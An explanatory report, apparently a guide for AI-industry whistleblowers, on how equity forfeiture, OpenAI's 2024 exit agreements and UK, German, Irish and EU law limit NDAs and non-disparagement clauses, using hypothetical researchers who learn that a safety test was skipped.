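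People who miss a share sale can end up better off if the price later rises. By November, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If the share price rose in line with the valuation, people who sold in August got about a third less than the November price. Jinrongjie reports that Anthropic's employee sale earlier in 2026 fell short of the $5–6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some employees chose to wait for a better price after a listing. Someone who has just borrowed money to exercise options may not be able to wait.

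### Selling shares after a listing

When a company lists on the stock market, employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares on it. Under a lock-up agreement, existing shareholders promise not to sell for a set period, so that they don't flood the market. Share plans often contain a similar promise, which still binds people after they leave.

Anthropic applied publicly to list its shares in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this early release covered current and former employees and consultants, up to a combined limit of 10% of the group's restricted holdings.

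Holders must wait longer to sell the other 90%. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts about 1.3 billion shares that holders may sell in four stages between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company publishes its annual results, and the rest over the next year. These figures include shares that belong to Anthropic's business partners, so they do not show how quickly any one employee can sell. The delay can cost holders money. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.30, a fall of about a fifth, though still above the offer price of $83.

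About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly hold $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of nearly $44 million each, although early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

The listing matters to someone who wants to speak out mainly because Anthropic will no longer control who can sell shares. Once the lock-up ends, former employees can sell their vested shares through an ordinary broker, even if they have criticised the company.

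OpenAI's former staff can't yet sell their shares freely. In June 2026, the company filed confidential paperwork for a listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but it has not announced a date. Sarycheva (2026), in a Russian-language news report, says the listing may slip to 2027. Until the company lists, former staff mostly depend on sales that it organises or approves.

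A listing also creates a legal danger for potential whistleblowers. Both American and British law forbid people to trade listed shares on the basis of important information that the public doesn't have. If the London researcher's company were listed, news of the skipped test might move the share price. A researcher who sold their shares the day before going to a newspaper could be investigated for insider dealing, even if they only wanted to warn the public. A preset trading plan, which sells shares automatically on later dates, wouldn't solve the problem, because American rules require people to set one up before they learn the inside information. It is usually safest not to sell until the information is public.

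### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, several well-known researchers left OpenAI and said very little about why. Piper (2024) offered an explanation in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, a report for the news site Vox. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, they could lose all their vested equity.

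New recruits had little reason to expect this. Their paperwork said they would have to sign a "general release" when they left, a phrase lawyers normally use for a simple waiver of legal claims. The document OpenAI gave them on departure was much longer. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that it also contained a confidentiality agreement covering the release itself, an arbitration clause, a non-disparagement clause, and promises not to recruit colleagues or interfere with the business.

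Departing employees who did not sign the exit papers within 60 days would lose their units. Vox later obtained hundreds of pages of documents and found two cases in which the papers expired after only seven days. That is little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk millions of dollars, especially for someone who has just lost their salary.

OpenAI could also put pressure on departing employees because its documents let it exclude them from the tender offers in which they could sell their units. A former employee could therefore keep all their units and still never receive any money for them. This threat was arguably more useful to the company than threatening to cancel units, since it could exclude someone without taking away any property and could do so again at each sale.

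The day after the first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. He invited worried former employees to contact him.

The leaked papers cast doubt on Altman's claim of ignorance. According to Business Insider, he signed incorporation documents on 10 April 2023 for the company that held employees' equity. Those documents contained the powers to take equity back. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed papers with similar terms. Altman's signature shows that he approved the powers, but not that he knew how staff were using them against individual leavers. Chief executives sign many long documents they haven't read closely. Still, the terms were hardly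 a clerical error, because they appeared in both the incorporation documents and the letters to leavers.

OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, but that isn't very reassuring either. Most people apparently signed, so the company didn't have to carry out its threat.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI. The *New York Times* reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. When he refused, he had good reason to believe he would lose it.

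Giving up the exit money left Kokotajlo free to state his opinions, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that when he and others spoke to the press in June 2024, he made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories of the "right to warn" letter said so little.

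### What OpenAI's retreat covered

On 23 May 2024, less than a week after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers.

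The letter did not mention any right to join tender offers, so the company's threat to exclude former staff from these share sales remained. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had separately promised current and former staff the same access to the sales, with the same limits on how much they could sell.

A letter from OpenAI to a named former employee is fairly good evidence in court of a binding promise, particularly if that person relied on it by speaking publicly. American courts can enforce a promise because someone relied on it, even if that person gave nothing in return. OpenAI's general statement about future tender offers is weaker evidence, since the company could say that it had only described its current policy. Nobody seems to have tested either promise in court.

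The retreat also had clear limits:

- Former employees remained bound by their confidentiality agreements, so they could criticise OpenAI but not reveal its secrets.
- People with mutual non-disparagement clauses, which typically come from individually negotiated settlements, still could not criticise the company.
- OpenAI did not promise to hold a tender offer at any particular time, or at all.
- Unvested equity still lapsed.

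It also didn't bind any other company. Whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements that summer, but the company seems to have made the change mainly out of embarrassment. It was competing for researchers who could easily work elsewhere, and many of them cared about the issue. An employee at a less prominent start-up can't count on the same public reaction.

### Good and bad leavers in the UK

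UK share plans commonly class departing employees as good or bad leavers. Someone who leaves because of illness or redundancy is usually a good leaver, while someone who commits serious misconduct is a bad one. Plans vary on resignation, but many treat anyone who resigns as a bad leaver, and few make an exception for people who resign for reasons of conscience. At some private companies, a bad leaver must sell back even shares they already own, often for the lower of market value and what they paid.

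English courts usually enforce such terms. In *Nosworthy v Instinctif Partners* (2019), an employee who resigned had to hand back her shares for a nominal sum. She argued that the clause was a penalty, which English law doesn't allow, and that the bargain was unconscionable. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected both arguments. The Supreme Court had already made the penalty argument difficult in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015) by holding that a clause is a penalty only if it punishes a breach of contract out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interests. Resigning with proper notice is not a breach, so a clause triggered by resignation may not fall under the rule against penalties.

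A clause that takes equity from people who later criticise the company is more open to challenge, because the loss follows a breach of contract. The company would have to show a legitimate interest in preventing criticism and explain why taking, say, $300,000 was a proportionate response to one social media post. The considerable leeway that English courts give companies in deals between well-advised parties would not extend to a standard form handed to a departing employee.

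Courts may also refuse to enforce clauses that penalise people for joining a competitor. In *Bull v Pitney-Bowes* (1967), a company pension scheme allowed the employer to stop a former employee's pension if he worked for a rival. The High Court treated this as a restraint of trade, subject to the same rule that limits non-compete clauses. The case could help an objector who wants to move to a more careful developer, but not an objector whose former employer objects only to what they say.

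Boards often have discretion to treat a researcher who resigns as a good leaver. A sympathetic board can use this to help the researcher, but the company can also offer to let them keep equity they would otherwise lose in return for signing a non-disparagement clause. This differs from OpenAI's terms, which threatened to take away equity people had already earned, because the researcher has no prior right to the equity being offered, though they may feel just as much pressure to stay quiet.

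Employees who hold options under the UK's Enterprise Management Incentives scheme, which is for smaller companies, also face a tax deadline. They can normally exercise their options without paying income tax if the exercise price was at least the market value when they received them. To keep the full benefit, they must exercise within 90 days of leaving. After that, they owe income tax on any rise in value since they left. The company's plan may set an earlier deadline, or cancel the options as soon as the person resigns.

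This scheme is unlikely to help the London researcher. Since April 2026 it has been open to companies with fewer than 500 employees and assets of up to £120 million, and the leading American developers exceeded those limits long ago. It is more useful to staff at young British AI companies.

### Germany's ruling on vested options

In March 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court gave employees who leave much stronger protection than they have in England. *10 AZR 67/24* (2025) concerned a customer manager who had resigned from a private company after about two and a half years. He held virtual options, which pay cash as if the holder owned real options. His would pay only if the company was bought or listed on a stock exchange.

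By the time he left, 31.25% of his options had vested. The plan cancelled all vested options immediately if an employee resigned or was dismissed for misconduct. Employees who left for other reasons lost theirs in stages over two years. The company argued that the options were a voluntary benefit and only gave employees a chance of making money, so cancelling them did not take away anything the manager had earned. The two lower courts ruled in the company's favour.

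The Federal Labour Court disagreed and held that he kept his options. It treated them as pay for work he had already done. Vesting paused during unpaid leave, which suggested that the options rewarded work and not just loyalty. The court also thought that immediate cancellation made it too hard to resign. Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Labor Court Strengthens Employee Rights for Virtual Stock Options* (2025) explains that an employee might have to stay for years to keep the options, without knowing whether a sale or listing would ever happen.

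The court also rejected the staged cancellation, because the options lapsed twice as fast as they had vested. The ruling departed from the court's 2008 decision, which had allowed companies to cancel vested options when an employee left.

*German Federal Labour Court Rules on Virtual Share Options and Exit Bonuses* (Leder, Dehmel and Hoelzer, 2025) says that former employees may now be entitled to a payout even if the sale or listing happens years after they leave. But DLA Piper's *Expiration clauses for stock options* (2025) notes that the court left open the possibility of a gradual expiry that mirrors the vesting period, so options that took four years to vest might take four years to expire. Senior managers may also get less protection. According to Compound's *VSOP Germany founder guide on leaver clauses and vesting*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted stricter leaver terms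 for some management shareholdings in February 2026.

The ruling would have been a serious obstacle to OpenAI's 2024 terms if German law had applied to them. If a company can't cancel vested options when an employee resigns, it would struggle to justify cancelling them because the employee didn't also promise to stay silent. The reasoning applies to standard terms that employees have no real chance to negotiate, and most AI companies' plans use such terms.

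The ruling's protection is much less certain for a Berlin employee who holds equity in an American parent. The parent's plan will probably specify American law, and the parent can argue that the equity is separate from the German employment contract. That argument succeeded in a different context in 2022, when the Federal Labour Court excluded an American parent's RSUs from the compensation that a German subsidiary owed for a non-compete clause, because the subsidiary had not promised the RSUs itself. An employee in Germany would therefore be better off if the employment contract promised the equity, and not just a letter from the parent.

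The ruling doesn't bind courts in other EU countries. The Dublin colleague could cite it, but Irish courts are more likely to start from the wording of the plan, much as English courts do.

### Is losing equity a form of retaliation?

The Employment Rights Act protects whistleblowers from any "detriment", meaning harm short of dismissal. This includes deliberate failures to act, so leaving someone out of a tender offer can qualify. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the protection also covers harm a former employer does after the job ends.

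The researcher would find it harder to prove why they lost the equity. If unvested equity lapses for everyone who resigns, the researcher loses it because they resigned, not because they made a report. This changes if the company singles them out, for example by denying them the good-leaver treatment it gave colleagues in the same position. Under *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the report need only have materially influenced the company's decision, and the employer has to show why it acted as it did.

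If the company dismisses the researcher for making a report, or treats them so badly that they can claim constructive dismissal, the tribunal can include lost equity in their compensation. Share plans often state that leavers can't claim damages for lost options. The High Court upheld such a clause in *Micklefield v SAC Technology* (1990), but that was a contract claim. A contract can't normally exclude claims under the Employment Rights Act.

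The biggest gap in this protection is that the Californian parent controls tender offers, while the Act mainly covers what the employer, its staff and its agents do. If the parent acted alone, the British subsidiary could say it had done nothing. The researcher would have a much better case if the London office had supplied the list of eligible leavers or advised the parent to exclude the researcher, because that would be the employer's own act. Emails about how the company drew up the list could decide the case.

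Even a successful claim might be worth less than expected. A person excluded from a sale still owns the shares, so the delay may be their only loss. Someone wrongly excluded from OpenAI's August 2026 sale could have been richer on paper by November than if they had sold. A tribunal can also award compensation for injury to feelings, but those awards are small compared with AI researchers' equity.

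EU law, as written, is broader. The whistleblowing directive defines retaliation as any direct or indirect work-related act or omission that is prompted by a report and causes unjustified harm, and it explicitly includes financial loss and threats. An employee who has made a valid report and then receives a letter threatening their vested equity may therefore have a claim even if the company never carries out the threat. The directive also protects shareholders and former workers, and requires the company to prove that it had a good reason for its actions.

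The Dublin colleague may also be able to sue the Californian parent. Section 13 of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 lets a whistleblower sue anyone who harms them because of a protected disclosure, not just their employer. The colleague would still have to persuade an Irish court that it had jurisdiction, and perhaps ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

Neither system works well against terms like OpenAI's, because the company gave departing employees the same documents whether or not they had reported anything. The threat came before any report and was meant to prevent criticism in general. An employee who hadn't reported anything would have to challenge the agreement itself, either as an unfair contract or as an unlawful restriction on what they could disclose.

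## What can a non-disclosure agreement lawfully forbid?

An AI company has good reasons to keep some information secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on rented computers, remove its safeguards with a little extra training and pass it on. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the forum 4chan about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. They soon spread too widely for Meta to get them back.

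Training methods can save a competitor years of costly experiments, and a description of a security weakness helps attackers until the company fixes it. Customers' data can include medical questions and private messages, which data protection law requires the company to keep safe. Giving trade secrets to a foreign power is a crime under the National Security Act 2023, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, whether or not the person signed an NDA.

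According to *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, the UK Government's factsheet on its recent reforms, companies may still use NDAs to protect commercially sensitive information, ideas and intellectual property, but not to stop a worker from whistleblowing.

There is much less reason to keep the skipped test secret, because an attacker who heard about it would learn at most that the model's safeguards might be worth probing.

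### Section 43J and protected disclosures

The main British limit on secrecy clauses is section 43J of the Employment Rights Act, which makes a term void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure (*Part IVA Protected disclosures*, 2024). The rule covers any agreement between a worker and their employer, including employment contracts, exit agreements and agreements to drop legal claims. A worker can therefore accept money to settle a claim and still report the wrongdoing behind it.

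The words "in so far as" leave the rest of the clause in force. Suppose the researcher has promised not to disclose any non-public information to anyone. The promise can't prevent a report to a regulator about the skipped test if the report meets the conditions for protection, but it still prohibits the researcher from sending the test questions to a friend or describing the next model to a rival.

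The researcher must judge in advance whether the report is protected. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* lists the relevant kinds of wrongdoing, including likely danger to health or safety and deliberate concealment of such a danger. Protection also depends on who receives the report. If a court later decides that the report was not protected, section 43J does not apply, and the researcher may have broken a valid contract.

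Former workers can still use the section. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a disclosure can be protected even if the worker makes it after the job has ended.

A bigger problem for AI staff is that section 43J covers agreements between a worker and "his employer", while the researcher's confidentiality agreement may be with the Californian parent company. The researcher could rely instead on section 203, the Act's general ban on contracting out, which isn't limited to agreements with an employer. That argument seems reasonable, but it is less secure than one based on the plain words of section 43J.

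### The public-interest defence

Employees also owe a duty of confidence that doesn't depend on any contract. If the company sues for breach of that duty, or of a secrecy clause, the researcher can argue that the public interest justified the disclosure.

The defence grew out of *Gartside v Outram* (1856), in which a firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing that it had cheated customers. The judge held that nobody can owe a duty to keep wrongdoing secret. *NDAs after the Victims and Courts Act 2026* (Hanstock, 2026) calls this the iniquity rule.

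Later judges widened it. The most useful case for AI researchers is *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), about a breath-testing device that the police used to convict drunk drivers. Two technicians left the manufacturer and gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on the device's accuracy. The manufacturer obtained an injunction, a court order forbidding publication, but the Court of Appeal lifted it. The newspaper didn't have to show that the manufacturer had done anything wrong, because the public had a serious interest in knowing that the device might lead to wrongful convictions.

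The court applied the same reasoning to copyright. That reasoning would help the researcher with a memo about the skipped test, because the company probably owns the memo.

The analogy is imperfect because the technicians had documents suggesting that the breath-testing device gave wrong readings, whereas the researcher knows only that a test is missing. The device was also already being used on the public. The researcher's defence would be stronger if the company had told customers or the government that it had tested the model.

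Judges also consider who received the information. In *Francome v Mirror Group* (1984), a newspaper had tapes of a jockey's private telephone calls that allegedly showed breaches of racing rules. The Court of Appeal kept an injunction against publication, partly because the newspaper could have taken the tapes to the police or the Jockey Club. By the same logic, the researcher is in a stronger position if they tell a regulator than if they tell a newspaper.

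People's wish to know the information does not by itself justify disclosing it. In *Prince of Wales v Associated Newspapers* (2006), the Court of Appeal asked whether the public interest justified breaking the duty of confidence, and held that it did not in the case of the prince's private journals. Judges also give some weight to the promise of confidentiality itself, so the outcome is hard to predict.

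The defence can help in cases that section 43J may not reach, such as a claim by the Californian parent or against a journalist. It also works against most trade secret claims, because the UK's trade secrets regulations treat a disclosure as unlawful only if it is a breach of confidence. But it doesn't protect the researcher against dismissal, so they need whistleblower law for that.

### What EU law overrides

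Article 21 of the EU's whistleblowing directive gives clearer protection. People who report or publish information in line with the directive do not violate any duty of secrecy and are not liable for the disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. They can use this as a defence against claims over confidentiality, copyright, defamation and trade secrets.

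Article 21 also protects people from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. According to the directive's introductory text, this protection covers copying documents or taking them off the premises in breach of a contract.

English law gives less protection to employees who gather evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to prove that it was insecure, and then told the school. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in, because the law protected his report but not the way he had investigated.

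Under Article 24, no agreement, policy, form or condition of employment can waive or limit these rights. The article specifically covers arbitration agreements that people sign before a dispute begins.

Even so, much of an ordinary NDA remains enforceable. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential AI whistleblowers, explain that people may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. The Dublin colleague could report that nobody ran the test, name the model and say who decided to skip it. They would not need to hand over the weights, and probably not the test questions either.

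These rights also depend on a suspected breach of EU law. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model, which is the Dublin colleague's situation.

Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive may protect someone who speaks out even if the company broke no law. It requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" seems broader than lawbreaking and could include a company quietly ignoring its own published safety policy. Germany's version depends on whether the disclosure was suited to protecting the public interest, so it puts less weight on the person's motives.

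The article has other exceptions, including ones for freedom of expression and for disclosures that workers need to make to their representatives. But it applies only to trade secret claims. The company could still sue for breach of contract or dismiss the employee, who would then need protection under the whistleblowing directive or national law.

Ireland has a broader counterpart to section 43J. Section 23 of the Protected Disclosures Act 2014 voids a term in any agreement, not only one with an employer, so far as the term purports to "prohibit or restrict" a protected disclosure. It would therefore also cover the Dublin colleague's agreement with the Californian parent.

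### Non-disparagement clauses and exit agreements

These rules apply whether a promise is called "confidentiality" or "non-disparagement". A promise not to criticise the company can't stop a protected disclosure, even one that makes the company look bad.

A protected disclosure has to convey facts. Someone who has signed a non-disparagement clause may therefore breach it by posting "I don't trust this company", even though telling the right regulator that the company skipped a named test may be lawful and does far more damage.

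Under English law, a company can normally enforce a non-disparagement clause if the employee freely agreed to it and received something in return. Enforcement could be difficult if the company demanded the promise in exchange for letting the employee keep equity they already owned, as OpenAI did until 2024. The employee could argue that they got nothing new, or that the company forced them to sign by threatening to take their property.

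A properly negotiated exit agreement is much stronger. In *ABC v Telegraph* (2018), a newspaper wanted to report allegations of misconduct against a businessman whose companies had settled complaints from five employees. The Court of Appeal temporarily barred publication. The employees had received substantial payments and independent legal advice, and their agreements allowed them to report crimes. A member of the House of Lords then used parliamentary privilege to name the businessman, Philip Green, who later dropped the case.

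The judgment gives AI companies a selfish reason to exempt whistleblowing from their agreements, since a court is more likely to uphold the rest of an agreement that leaves proper ways to report wrongdoing.

Solicitors who draft an abusive agreement may also have to answer to their regulator. The head of the Solicitors Regulation Authority has described improper use of NDAs as a "textbook" abuse of power (So, 2026, *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*). An employee can complain to the regulator about the company's British solicitors, though not about its lawyers in California.

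### Foreign law and arbitration

The London researcher keeps the right to bring a tribunal claim under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, even if the agreement contains a Californian choice-of-law clause or an arbitration clause. In *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof* (2011), a law firm tried to halt a member's whistleblowing claim by relying on the dispute clause in its partnership agreement. The High Court refused because section 203 of the Act made the clause void to the extent that it blocked the claim.

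The researcher is more exposed if the parent company brings the claim. It could start an arbitration in San Francisco for breach of its own confidentiality agreement, and the arbitrator might apply Californian law without considering section 43J. To collect damages from the researcher's assets in England, the parent would need an English court to enforce the award. The court can refuse on public policy grounds, and would have good reason to if the damages were for a protected disclosure.

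But if the researcher's shares are in an account that the parent administers, the parent could act without going to an English court, by trying to cancel the shares or refusing to transfer them.

The researcher might be able to stop such a claim abroad. In *Petter v EMC* (2015), an employee of a British subsidiary held stock units in its American parent, under a plan that sent disputes to Massachusetts courts. After he joined a competitor, the parent sued in Massachusetts to cancel some of his units. The Court of Appeal ordered the parent to stop, because the stock plan was closely tied to his employment and employers could sue British employees only in the employees' home courts.

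The decision relied on EU rules, but the UK Parliament kept a similar protection after Brexit. The same reasoning is less certain to stop an arbitration, which those rules treated separately from court proceedings.

Koivula and Koch say that people who work in the EU under a non-EU contract are still protected when they report breaches of EU law. Under Article 24 of the directive, an arbitration agreement like OpenAI's should also not deprive the Dublin colleague of their rights. An American arbitrator might disagree, so the colleague would do better to start a claim in Ireland.

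### How a company can enforce a valid secrecy term

A company that learns of a planned disclosure will usually ask for an injunction, since money can't make the information secret again. Someone who disobeys the injunction can go to prison for up to two years for contempt of court.

The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it harder to get an injunction against publication before a trial, because the company normally has to show that it would probably win. In *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), an accountant dismissed by a nightclub company had given a newspaper documents about the company's alleged corrupt dealings with a council official. The House of Lords lifted the injunction because the allegations were of serious public interest and the company hadn't shown that it was likely to win at trial.

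An AI company would probably get an injunction against someone about to publish model weights. It would have a harder time stopping a short, factual account of the skipped test, especially if the researcher had already told a regulator and got no response. Once information is widely available, an injunction usually serves little purpose. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to stop British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former MI5 officer's memoir, because the book was already on sale abroad.

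The company can also claim damages, but it must prove that the breach caused a loss. If weights leaked, the loss could be far more than any employee could pay. If the researcher revealed the skipped test, the company would have to show how much business it lost because customers learned the truth, and few companies would want to argue that in public. Even a weak claim can frighten people, though, because the losing side in the High Court usually pays most of the winner's legal costs.

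In rare cases, a court awards the profits from a disclosure instead of damages. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords let the government claim the royalties that George Blake, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, was due for his memoirs. The judges stressed that the case was exceptional, so a former AI employee who writes a book would probably face an ordinary damages claim.

Exit agreements often require people to repay money if they break a promise. The rule against penalties limits such terms, and a breach doesn't always end the company's own obligations. In *Duchy Farm Kennels v Steels* (2020), an employer stopped paying settlement instalments after the former employee told someone about the settlement. The High Court ordered it to keep paying because confidentiality was not central enough to the agreement for any breach to end it. Companies can avoid this result by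 stating clearly that payment depends on confidentiality.

### The UK limits due in January 2027

The UK will restrict NDAs further in January. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 24 November that victims of crime will be able to tell anyone about the crime, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA (*Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, 2026). New NDAs between workers and employers will also no longer stop people from speaking about harassment they experienced or saw at work.

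The rule on crime replaces a narrower one, under which victims have been free since October 2025 to tell certain people, such as the police and regulators, for certain purposes. BDBF's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) explains that the new rule removes the limits on whom victims can tell and why, and also covers allegations and the other side's response to them. Unlike whistleblowers, victims don't have to show that speaking is in the public interest. Hanstock notes that the rule applies to commercial NDAs too, with a narrow exception for national security.

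The workplace rule comes from the new section 202A of the Employment Rights Act. The UK Government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper from April, explains that the rule also covers discrimination and applies to non-disparagement clauses. It doesn't affect agreements signed before it takes effect. Someone who has been harassed and receives an exit agreement in December therefore has good reason to wait until the rule is in force before signing.

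Some NDAs about harassment or discrimination will remain valid. The ministerial statement *Implementing the Employment Rights Act 2025* (UK Parliament, 2026) says the government considered allowing them if the worker had independent advice or a cooling-off period. Even then, the worker could speak to people such as the police, a doctor or close family.

A warning about model safety generally falls outside both rules. *Disclosures by victims that cannot be precluded by agreement*, the current crime rule, covers only conduct that made the speaker a victim of crime, or that the speaker reasonably believes did. Skipping a safety test is not usually a crime. Even if it were part of a fraud, the victims would be the customers, not the researcher, who would probably have learned of it from documents. Skipping a test is also not harassment or discrimination, and the government states in its consultation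 paper that the workplace reform does not concern NDAs that protect trade secrets or sensitive commercial information.

There are a few exceptions. If managers lied about the test to persuade the researcher to buy shares, the researcher might be a victim of fraud. If colleagues harassed them over a protected philosophical belief about AI, they could describe the harassment and the company's response. Neither of these would let them publish everything they knew about the model.

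From January, an employee who sees a manager harass a colleague will be able to tell a newspaper. To tell a newspaper that the manager cancelled a dangerous-capability test, the employee will still have to meet the stricter conditions for whistleblowing.

### A sample clause, line by line

Suppose the British subsidiary offers the London researcher an exit agreement in February 2027 and the Irish subsidiary offers the Dublin colleague the same terms. The table applies if the January rules are in force and both employees had independent legal advice.

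| Term | London | Dublin | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will not disclose model weights, source code or customers' data." | Enforceable in almost all cases | Enforceable in almost all cases | A report of wrongdoing will rarely need this material. |
| "You will not disclose any other non-public information, including whether a safety test took place." | Void for protected disclosures, otherwise mostly enforceable | Void for protected disclosures, otherwise mostly enforceable | Even an unprotected disclosure may have a public-interest defence. |
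| "These duties apply to disclosures to regulators." | Void for protected disclosures, otherwise uncertain | Void for protected disclosures, otherwise uncertain | A court would be reluctant to punish an honest report to a regulator. |
| "You will not criticise the company." | Void for protected disclosures, otherwise enforceable | Void for protected disclosures, otherwise enforceable | Whistleblower law protects facts, not bare opinions. |
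| "You will give the company 14 days' notice before you contact a regulator." | Uncertain | Void for protected disclosures | UK law voids terms that "preclude" a disclosure, while Irish law also voids those that "restrict" one. |
| "You confirm that you know of no wrongdoing by the company." | Uncertain | Uncertain | The statement can't block a later report, but the company may say that the employee lied to get the money. |
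| "You will return all documents and keep no copies." | Enforceable in most cases | Partly void | Article 21 can protect copies that a whistleblower needed for a report. |
| "If you disclose anything about the company, you will repay your exit payment and lose your vested shares." | Probably void for protected disclosures, otherwise uncertain | Void for protected disclosures, otherwise uncertain | The loss may be an unlawful penalty even if the disclosure is not protected. |
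| "You will not discuss harassment that you experienced or saw at work." | Void, unless the agreement meets the conditions for an exception | Void, unless the employee asked for the term and other conditions are met | Ireland introduced its own limits in 2024. |
| "Californian law applies, and an arbitrator in San Francisco will decide all disputes." | Partly void | Partly void | The term can't remove statutory whistleblowing rights, but it may govern other disputes. |

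The fourteen-day notice requirement is riskier than it looks because it would give the company time to seek an injunction, and a dishonest manager time to delete the testing records. The London researcher could argue that the term precludes any report during that period, and the company would reply that it only delays reporting. A court would probably favour the researcher if the danger were urgent, but nobody should have to rely on that outcome.

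The researcher should sign the statement about wrongdoing only if it is true. If they sign it and report the skipped test a month later, the company will use it to attack their honesty. Instead, they could offer to list the concerns they have already raised.

An exception that states plainly what the employee may do would avoid most of these disputes:

> Nothing in this agreement, or in any other agreement or policy of the company or its group, prevents or restricts you from:
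>
> 1. making a disclosure that whistleblower law protects in any country where you work or have worked for the group;
> 2. reporting a suspected crime, or answering questions from a court, regulator or police force;
> 3. telling a government body responsible for AI safety, in confidence, about a risk that you reasonably believe is serious, even if the company has broken no law; or
> 4. taking confidential advice from a lawyer, doctor or trade union.
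>
> You do not need to tell the company first or ask its permission. Neither the company nor its group will cancel, reduce or delay any payment or equity, or exclude you from a share sale, because you do any of these things. You must not disclose more technical detail or personal data than you reasonably need to.

The third item goes further than the law requires. It would let the researcher report the skipped test without first working out whether a statute required the test, and the last sentence would still protect the model weights. The Californian parent should also sign the agreement, because a promise from the British subsidiary alone would not normally bind the parent, which controls the shares.

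## When does UK law protect a report to an employer or regulator?

Section 43J cancels a secrecy term only so far as the term blocks a protected disclosure, so the London researcher needs to know what counts as one. The rules come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added them to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A tribunal works through six questions:

1. Was the person a worker?
2. Did they disclose information?
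3. Did the information point to a type of wrongdoing on the Act's list?
4. Did they reasonably believe that it did?
5. Did they reasonably believe that the report was in the public interest?
6. Did they tell the right person?

A single "no" defeats the claim, however serious the danger was.

### Who counts as a worker?

The researcher is eligible for protection as an employee. This protection starts on the first day of the job, according to CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff.

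Many people who work on AI models aren't employees, but the Act also covers agency staff and anyone who has agreed to do work personally for a company, unless the company is really a customer of that person's own business. So someone who rates a model's answers through a staffing agency is probably protected, while a consultant who runs a business testing models for several developers probably isn't. In October 2026 the government proposed changes that would make it harder for companies to argue that their workers are self-employed, according to Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny*.

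The rule on agency staff might also help the researcher bring a claim against the Californian parent. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), a junior doctor had a contract with a hospital trust, while a national training body arranged his placements. The Court of Appeal held that both could be his employer for whistleblowing purposes if both largely set the terms of his work. If the British subsidiary had assigned the researcher to a team run from San Francisco, the researcher could argue that the parent was a second employer and was legally responsible for its own decisions about share sales. This argument would be weak for someone who simply works for the London office.

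Job applicants have no whistleblowing protection outside the National Health Service. The whistleblowing charity Protect argued for a wider rule in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), but the Court of Appeal held that Parliament had considered the question in 2015 and that judges should not disturb its decision. This gap matters in AI because a few developers hire from one another. If one rejects the researcher for reporting another, the researcher has no whistleblowing claim against the company that rejected them. They may have a claim against their old employer if it prompted the rejection, for example with a hostile reference.

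The Act doesn't say whether it covers work abroad, so judges have had to decide. It normally covers people who work in Great Britain. In *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012), the Supreme Court extended unfair dismissal law to a man who lived in Preston and worked alternate months in Libya, because his job had a strong enough connection with Britain. The London researcher would probably keep their rights during a six-month assignment to San Francisco under their British contract. A British citizen hired by the parent company in California on local terms would probably have no rights under the Act.

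### What counts as information?

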